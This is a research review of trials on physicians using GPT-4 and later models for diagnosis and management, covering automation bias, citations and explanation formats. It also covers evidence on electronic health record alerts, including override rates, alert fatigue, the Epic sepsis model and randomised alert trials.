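For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023, about half of them residents. All of them could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a random half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

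For each case, physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole grid without knowing who had used the model. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so a score of 76% is the share of available points earned, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than physicians without it. Even at the top of the confidence interval, using GPT-4 would have raised physicians' scores by 8 points, half of that difference.

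The trial was too small to rule out that GPT-4 helps physicians. Those who had it were more likely to reach a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, with an odds ratio of 1.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0. The model's 92% score comes from only 18 answers, three for each of the six cases. Empty boxes in the grid earned no points, which favours software that fills in every box over a physician mindful of the time.

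Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs over several attempts. Other proposed explanations are that physicians anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

### Later experiments with GPT-4

Goh's group next studied decisions about treatment and further testing in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). They gave 92 physicians five cases that revealed information in stages, as it would arrive in practice. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those with only their normal references. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the physicians who used it roughly matched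 it.

These results are weak evidence that language models help with management but not with diagnosis, because physicians with GPT-4 also did better on the second trial's diagnostic questions (56.8% against 45.8%) and the two trials' confidence intervals overlap. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the contrast could come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or how physicians used the model.

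In the management trial, graders gave credit for good answers but took nothing off for bad ones, so longer responses tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from using GPT-4 to 3.7 points, down from 6.5. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time reduced the gain only to 5.4 points. The share of responses that could have caused severe harm was about the same in both groups (7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without).

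In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians change their decisions after seeing advice from GPT-4. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either read a prepared GPT-4 response or chatted with the model, and could then revise their answer. Half the physicians saw a white man play the patient and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman, so the advice did not widen the gap between the two patients.

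The physicians were clearly willing to change their first answers. But everyone received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Much of the improvement was on the question of where to send the patient. At first, only 12% of physicians chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers tried the same prompts again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too, so it might have confirmed a physician's original mistake.

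### Which explanations have held up

Poor prompting cannot fully explain the 2024 puzzle. In some later experiments the researchers wrote the prompts and physicians only read the output, yet the physicians did worse than the model. In the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of decisions. Physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans, and most of the radiologists also saw ready-made GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

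Better instructions to the model may still help. *From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett and colleagues, followed up the 2024 trial using a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason through the case with the clinician. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians did better with this version than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. They did not clearly beat the model alone. Everett and colleagues changed both the instructions and the way clinician and model worked together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the instructions alone. Sánchez concluded that language models have not improved open-ended diagnosis, relying on the 2024 trial as the only randomised evidence. The result from Everett and colleagues weakens that conclusion.

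There is good evidence that physicians dismiss correct suggestions. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the model gave the right answer in 171 decisions that the physician had got wrong, and the physician rejected it in 61. It is less clear whether anchoring was the reason, because a physician who keeps a wrong answer may be attached to it or may have weighed the model's answer and found it unconvincing.

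### Current models and the physicians who use them

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models generally do better than physicians on written cases, including physicians who have AI help. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of models outperforming physicians in gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests with cost in mind and recommending treatment. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* is based on an April 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues.

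The most detailed comparison is by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *First, do NOHARM*. They built 100 cases from electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians, mostly specialists in the relevant field, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. A plan scored well if it included appropriate actions and avoided inappropriate ones, with more weight on the actions that mattered most to the patient.

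Following the models' plans exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. Every model also did worse when the researchers gave it extra details that should not have changed its advice.

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 fully qualified US generalists six of these cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and those who used AI still scored below leading models working alone. The 2024 puzzle therefore remains, in a milder form, with a much better model.

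The chat logs partly explain this. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. The model often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' own plans or the model's suggestions, because each missed things the other included.

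Some of these omissions may matter less than the scores imply. Many were advice to the patient or follow-up arrangements, which a physician might give in person without writing them in a plan. The software that graded the plans also tended to count a step as missing if the physician had only implied it. But both problems, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, affect models and physicians alike, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

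A larger limitation of written cases is that someone has already gathered and summarised the facts. In the invented case of the breathless woman, the main difficulty was finding out about her knee operation. A written case would probably have mentioned it in the first paragraph, and both the doctor and the model would have thought of a clot. Researchers can restore that difficulty by simulating the consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice, and the patient revealed only what they asked about.

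### The average effect

Bokov and colleagues cite two 2026 reviews, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, that combined the results of many studies. On average, clinicians with a language model diagnosed better than those without one. The effects varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the reviews found substantial risks of bias, including from the selective publication of favourable results.

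Part of the variation probably comes from what researchers use as the comparison.

| Experiment | Compared with | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Other physicians with conventional resources | 2 |
| Goh's group, management | Other physicians with conventional resources | 6.5 |
| Goh and colleagues, chest pain | The same physicians' first answers | about 18 |
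| Chanda and colleagues | The same physicians' first answers | 11.8 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Other radiologists without a model | 2.5 to 12.2, depending on the format |

The gains over physicians' own first answers are fairly large, but they include any benefit of a second look at the case. Gains are smaller in the trials that avoid this problem by comparing against a separate group using conventional resources. That comparison is also more practical, since a doctor without a language model can still look things up. The studies in the table differ too much in tasks and scoring to show how much the choice of comparison affects the gains.

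A positive average is also compatible with serious harm in the cases where the model is wrong.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the output of GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

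Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians were offered GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and they could also use conventional references. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

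Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a planted error in the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a test of the muscles' electrical activity that the physicians had never received. A physician could have caught this error by checking the advice against the case.

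| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by an average of 14.0 percentage points and the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis by 18.3 points across all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, physicians' diagnostic accuracy in those cases fell by about 37 points. The loss was presumably larger among physicians who read the advice.

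The trial had no group without a model, so part of the gap comes from correct advice helping physicians, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong and physicians responded in the same way, average diagnostic accuracy would fall by just under two points.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show that training does not work, although it is sometimes taken to do so. If untrained physicians given the same errors would have lost 28 points on the reasoning score, rather than the 14 that trained physicians lost, the course halved the damage. If they would also have lost 14, the course did nothing, and if they would have lost only ten, it made matters worse, perhaps by making physicians overconfident. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have had to assign physicians at random to take the course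 or not, then give both groups the same errors. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to errors of this kind after 20 hours of training.

### Citations and the two kinds of reliance

Many medical AI tools now show the sources behind their answers so that doctors can check them. Chanda and colleagues tested one such tool, CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

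Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse.

The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171 decisions) and the resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adoption rate | Resistance rate |
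|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians kept their right answer 92% of the time. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%). Chanda and colleagues think the misleading passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would have settled the question. Citations are supposed to help doctors check an answer, but these physicians may have looked quickly at a relevant passage instead of checking properly.

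However, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, rather than being randomly assigned good or bad ones. They may have read a passage generously if they already found the answer plausible, or strictly if they were sure it was wrong. If so, the rating partly reflects a decision the physician had already made, and the citation caused less of the difference than the table suggests. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations.

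The resistance rates come from only 48 decisions. The confidence intervals are about 17% to 53% for answers that seemed supported and 79% to 100% for the others. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Giving weight to citations was reasonable in itself. For the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Under-reliance accounted for more wrong answers than over-reliance in this experiment. Physicians rejected 61 correct answers that would have fixed a mistake, but gave up only 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones. In the other six cases where physicians gave up a right answer, CORA had agreed with their first choice. Even when no citation seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 decisions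 where either it or the physician, but not both, was right.

The balance would be different with another model. CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. A more accurate model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to resist, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

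### Fluent text and explanations

Researchers often suspect that language models are especially persuasive because they write so well, but this has not yet been shown. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial by Qazi and colleagues calls the effect a "fluency trap", but the trial could not isolate it because both groups received fluent text and only the correctness of the advice differed. Sánchez considers the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

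Spitzer and colleagues varied how GPT-4 presented its advice to radiologists. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. A control group worked without the model. Compared with the controls, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning, 5.0 higher with the plain answer and 2.5 higher with the list. Only the difference for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

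When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain answer, although the reasoning was three times as long. With the list of five diagnoses, they gave the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. So more persuasive text did not simply make people defer more, or the step-by-step reasoning would have done the most damage. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a radiologist something to check, whereas a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility.

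This explanation fits the idea that the effort of checking advice matters, but the evidence for it is limited. GPT-4's mistakes differed between formats. Of the 20 cases, it got four wrong with step-by-step reasoning and five wrong with the plain answer, and its first choice was wrong in seven of the lists. Some of the extra errors in the other two formats may have been on cases that radiologists would have got wrong anyway. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

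Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed more with proposed diagnoses that came with a model's explanation, although the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers, even when the citations were picked at random. But explanations and citations add content, or seem to, so neither result separates the effect of good writing from that of content. An experiment could do so by giving physicians the same wrong diagnosis and the same facts in either polished or clumsy prose.

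### Human and AI labels

In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses worse by about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or from a radiologist. This suggests that doctors may not defer to a language model just because it is a machine.

A randomised study of internal medicine faculty, reported in October 2026, reached a similar result for written consultations. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. Together, the two experiments suggest that doctors' over-reliance on language models mostly reflects how they take advice from anyone.

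Doctors who follow both sources equally often could still be biased towards the machine if they think less of its advice, as seemed to be true of the radiologists in the X-ray experiment. The internists rated both sources equally highly, so following them equally often is easier to justify.

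## What logs, audits and trials show about alerts

In the experiments described so far, clinicians had mostly agreed to look at the advice. On a ward, much of the advice comes as unrequested alerts, and clinicians dismiss most of them, often within seconds. The record system logs these dismissals, so researchers can study millions of them.

### From trigger to click

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule behind an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function. Whenever someone opened an inpatient's chart, the software checked the patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It triggered the alert if creatinine had risen by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week.

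The alert appeared only to people who could order treatment. It had an option to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of tests. Clinicians who clicked to agree or disagree did not see it again for 48 hours, but it still appeared to everyone else who opened the chart. The system generated 226,316 alerts for the study's 6,030 patients, about 38 each, but for half of the patients it logged the alerts without showing them.

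A log typically records when the alert appeared, who saw it and which button they clicked. If they overrode the alert, meaning they dismissed it without doing what it advised, the log may also record their reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) analysed 1,243 appearances of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them. The most common reasons they gave were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are all sensible next steps, and some of these doctors may have changed the treatment later.

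A log can also record an override when the alert worked. In the invented case of the breathless woman, the doctor might have closed the low-potassium alert and ordered potassium from another screen. Studies can also overcount acceptance, because some count an alert as accepted if the clinician merely opens the suggested orders.

### Override rates and justified overrides

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The paper's own study covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost no warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

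More recent figures are similar. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours of their time. That is about five seconds per alert, which is too short to check the alert against the chart.

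An average rate can combine alerts with very different effects. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Together they stopped 33%.

A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are making mistakes. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the records behind 382 medication alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably more relevant than this. Doctors did not override 182 of the alerts. Since only 28 alerts were relevant in total, at least 154 of these were not, so a low override rate would not have shown good judgement either.

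An override rate doesn't show whether a doctor overrode the right alerts. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 73 matter, and each overrides 927. If one acts on exactly the 73 that matter and the other clicks at random, the second doctor will miss about 68 of them. Only a review of the patients' charts could reveal this difference. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are often justified but that some have preceded serious harm, including deaths.

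### Explanations of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' responses to alerts after they have seen many irrelevant or repeated ones. Researchers often infer it from high override rates alone, but those rates could also reflect sound decisions about poor alerts. Ancker and colleagues compared several possible causes using records of more than 430,000 visits between 2010 and 2013. Their results are clearest for reminders, because clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the acceptance rate could not fall much further.

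| Possible cause | What the researchers measured | Effect on acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts | Reminders per visit | 30% lower for each additional reminder |
| Repetition | Share of reminders already shown to the same clinician for the same patient that year | 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points |
| Workload | Visits per year | No clear effect |
| Loss of novelty | Monthly acceptance of six new reminders | No consistent decline |

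The effect of the number of alerts is hard to separate from the effect of patients' needs. A patient with six diseases triggers more reminders than a healthy one and also leaves the doctor less time for each. Ancker and colleagues corrected for this roughly, by adjusting for the average number of conditions each clinician's patients had. Unexpectedly, they also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, and they cite two earlier analyses in which the number of alerts was unrelated to override rates. The best evidence that more alerts do harm is a chart review they cite, which found that inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts were associated with only one factor, the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

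Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. Clinicians overrode repeated reminders 88% of the time if they had overridden the first one, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. This could reflect fatigue, or clinicians could simply be sticking to their original decisions. If a doctor accepts 25 of 100 different reminders and the system then repeats 25 of the rejected ones, the acceptance rate falls from 25% to 20% even if the doctor makes the same decisions again.

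The test of workload was weak because it relied on the number of visits a clinician had in a year, which is a poor guide to whether they were running 40 minutes late when an alert appeared. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

The evidence is mixed on whether responses to alerts fall as the novelty wears off. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, which patients had increasingly received elsewhere as the season went on. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

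*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes an alert for patients with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians accepted the alert more often when the variant had a stronger effect (70% against 61%). The largest difference was between patients who had taken such painkillers before and those who had not, with acceptance of 40% and 96% respectively, as calculated from the paper's counts. This pattern looks more like a response to relevance than like fatigue, because a warning matters less to a doctor whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble.

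Other studies also suggest that relevance matters. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Low relevance therefore seems the best-supported explanation, and repetition may matter largely because a repeated alert rarely contains new information.

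Override rates can fall after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts even if clinicians become no more attentive. At one hospital cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after such a change. If pharmacists had overridden 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital had removed 50 of those 93, they would have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

### The false alarms of a sepsis model

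Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of record systems, released a model that scored every inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

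From these counts, the model's sensitivity was 33%, and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly left alone) was 83%. About 7% of patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, then:

- 70 have sepsis, of whom the model flags 23 (0.33 × 70) and misses 47.
- 930 do not, and the model wrongly flags 158 of them (0.17 × 930).

Only 23 of the 181 flagged patients, about one in eight, have sepsis. Of the 819 patients without an alert, 47 have sepsis, a risk of 5.7%, which is only slightly below the 7% before the model ran. A doctor who relaxed because there was no alert would therefore be making the omission error described earlier.

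Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. The alert could therefore have sped up treatment for one in 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

A clinician at the bedside could not have worked out any of this. Clinicians notice false alarms, but many of the patients who trigger them are ill enough that the alarm seems reasonable. When the model misses a case, no alert appears, and the doctor who diagnoses it has no particular reason to think about the model. Each doctor also sees too few cases to judge. A doctor with 100 patients would see about seven cases of sepsis. If the model has a 33% chance of catching each one, about one such doctor in six would see it catch at least four, and might reasonably conclude that it finds most cases. Measuring the miss rate requires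 identifying every septic patient in the hospital, with or without an alert, and applying the same definition to all of them. Sánchez likewise observes that clinicians can recognise an individual contradiction but did not detect this model's poor performance across patients in routine use.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported better results partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A patient whose doctor had already started treatment would therefore score higher, and the model's measured accuracy would partly reflect the doctor's suspicion.

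In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. In the Michigan study, the original model had given a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The new version did so 82% to 92% of the time, and it outperformed the original at all four systems.

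When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, its specificity ranged from 83% in Michigan to 96% at a Cleveland health system. The table applies the Oregon figures, 60% sensitivity and 88% specificity, to the same 1,000 patients. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is approximate.

| Per 1,000 patients, 70 with sepsis | Original model | Version 2, Oregon figures |
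|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 23 | 42 |
| Missed cases | 47 | 28 |
| False alarms | 158 | 112 |

The new version is clearly better, but most of the patients it flags still do not have sepsis. The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who became septic within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%.

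Clinicians may also see many more false alarms than these figures suggest. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, but when results are counted by hospital stay, a single score above the threshold before sepsis begins counts as a success. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) counted each prediction separately and found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeats for some hours after each alert, which reduces interruptions but does not make the alerts more accurate.

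Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts could also make the model look more accurate than it is, because their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. They did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

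### Results that clinicians open but do not follow up

Some notifications are about a finding that is almost certainly real, such as a suspicious shadow on a scan. False alarms are less of a problem with these, and the danger is that nobody acts on the finding.

*Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal images in a US Veterans Affairs clinic system. Clinicians did not open 217 of them (18%). Four weeks later, 92 patients (7.7%) had not received timely follow-up. This rate was 9.7% when nobody had opened the alert and 7.3% when someone had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians had therefore opened the alert for about 71 of the 92 patients.

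A log would show those 71 notifications as delivered and read. The clinician may have opened one between patients and meant to come back to it, or assumed that a colleague would deal with it. The study also found that follow-up failed more often when the system notified two clinicians instead of one, which fits the second possibility, because people can feel less responsible for a result when others receive it too.

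Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, report that many clinicians complain that alerts and reminders overload them and could make them miss important information. But systems can also lack useful notifications. One of the Australian junior doctors wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day tracking them.

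### Two randomised trials with unexpected effects

Researchers have to compare similar cases with and without an alert to learn whether it helps patients, because logs and audits cannot show this. Wilson and colleagues did so with their kidney alert at six US hospitals. The software randomly assigned each patient to a visible alert or a silent one that only the researchers could see.

The kidney injury alert made no difference to patients' outcomes overall. Within 14 days, kidney injury had worsened, or the patient had needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it. Clinicians had noticed the alert, but it changed their record-keeping more than their treatment. They recorded kidney injury in 70% of patients with the alert and 63% without it, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. The alert gave no advice specific to the patient, and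 no treatment reliably reverses the condition, so knowing about it sooner may not have helped much.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it (59 deaths against 33). Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts explained the difference, and none did. The death rate at these hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low.

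Chance is still a possible explanation. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% both with and without the alert, so the excess deaths in two hospitals were offset by slightly fewer deaths in the other four. Even if the alert had no effect anywhere, some way of dividing the hospitals would show harm in one group and benefit in the other, though the difference would rarely be this large. The result does not establish that the alert killed anyone, but it is a good reason not to assume that alerts are harmless, an assumption used to justify running the trial without patients' consent.

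Another trial, described by Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, tested an alert that was hard to override. Doctors sometimes prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes dangerous bleeding more likely. The system blocked the second drug for a randomly chosen half of nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. To override the block, these clinicians had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia. The other clinicians saw no alert, but a pharmacist would phone them about the risk.

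Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases where it was blocked, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the other group. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, because some pharmacists may have called later. The effect was strongest in the first three months and declined after that, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hard stop also delayed or blocked needed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Records showed no resulting infection or clot, but the ethics board stopped the trial early. It had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians.

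Strom and Schinnar concede that nobody knows whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. The trial does show that a low override rate can be a bad sign, because an alert that is hard to dismiss also stops doctors who have good reason to override it.

### Evidence that alerts improve care

Other kidney alerts have done somewhat better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with a lower risk of kidney injury getting worse and with more dialysis. The extra dialysis could mean either better care or overtreatment.

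A more specific alert may help more. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts about patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Zoler (2022) reported in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors stopped more of these drugs when they saw the alert, and that one subgroup of patients did better.

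Results also depend on how researchers test an alert. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better patient outcomes, while the three randomised trials were less favourable. Many non-randomised studies compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert, so their results also include the effects of anything else that improved in the meantime.

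Bell, Khimji and colleagues reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025). Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies (89%) but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Most studies did not measure patients' health. Seven of those that did found a benefit. Two of the seven were randomised trials, one of which found shorter stays in intensive care and the other a lower risk of injury. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

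Some before-and-after studies check whether something other than the alert could explain their results. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), the share of patients with bacterial sinusitis who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after a clinic alert went live. The researchers also tracked supportive care for sinusitis, which they did not expect the alert to change. It rose only from 66% to 71%, a difference that could be due to chance, so a general improvement in sinusitis care probably does not explain the rise in best antibiotic treatment.

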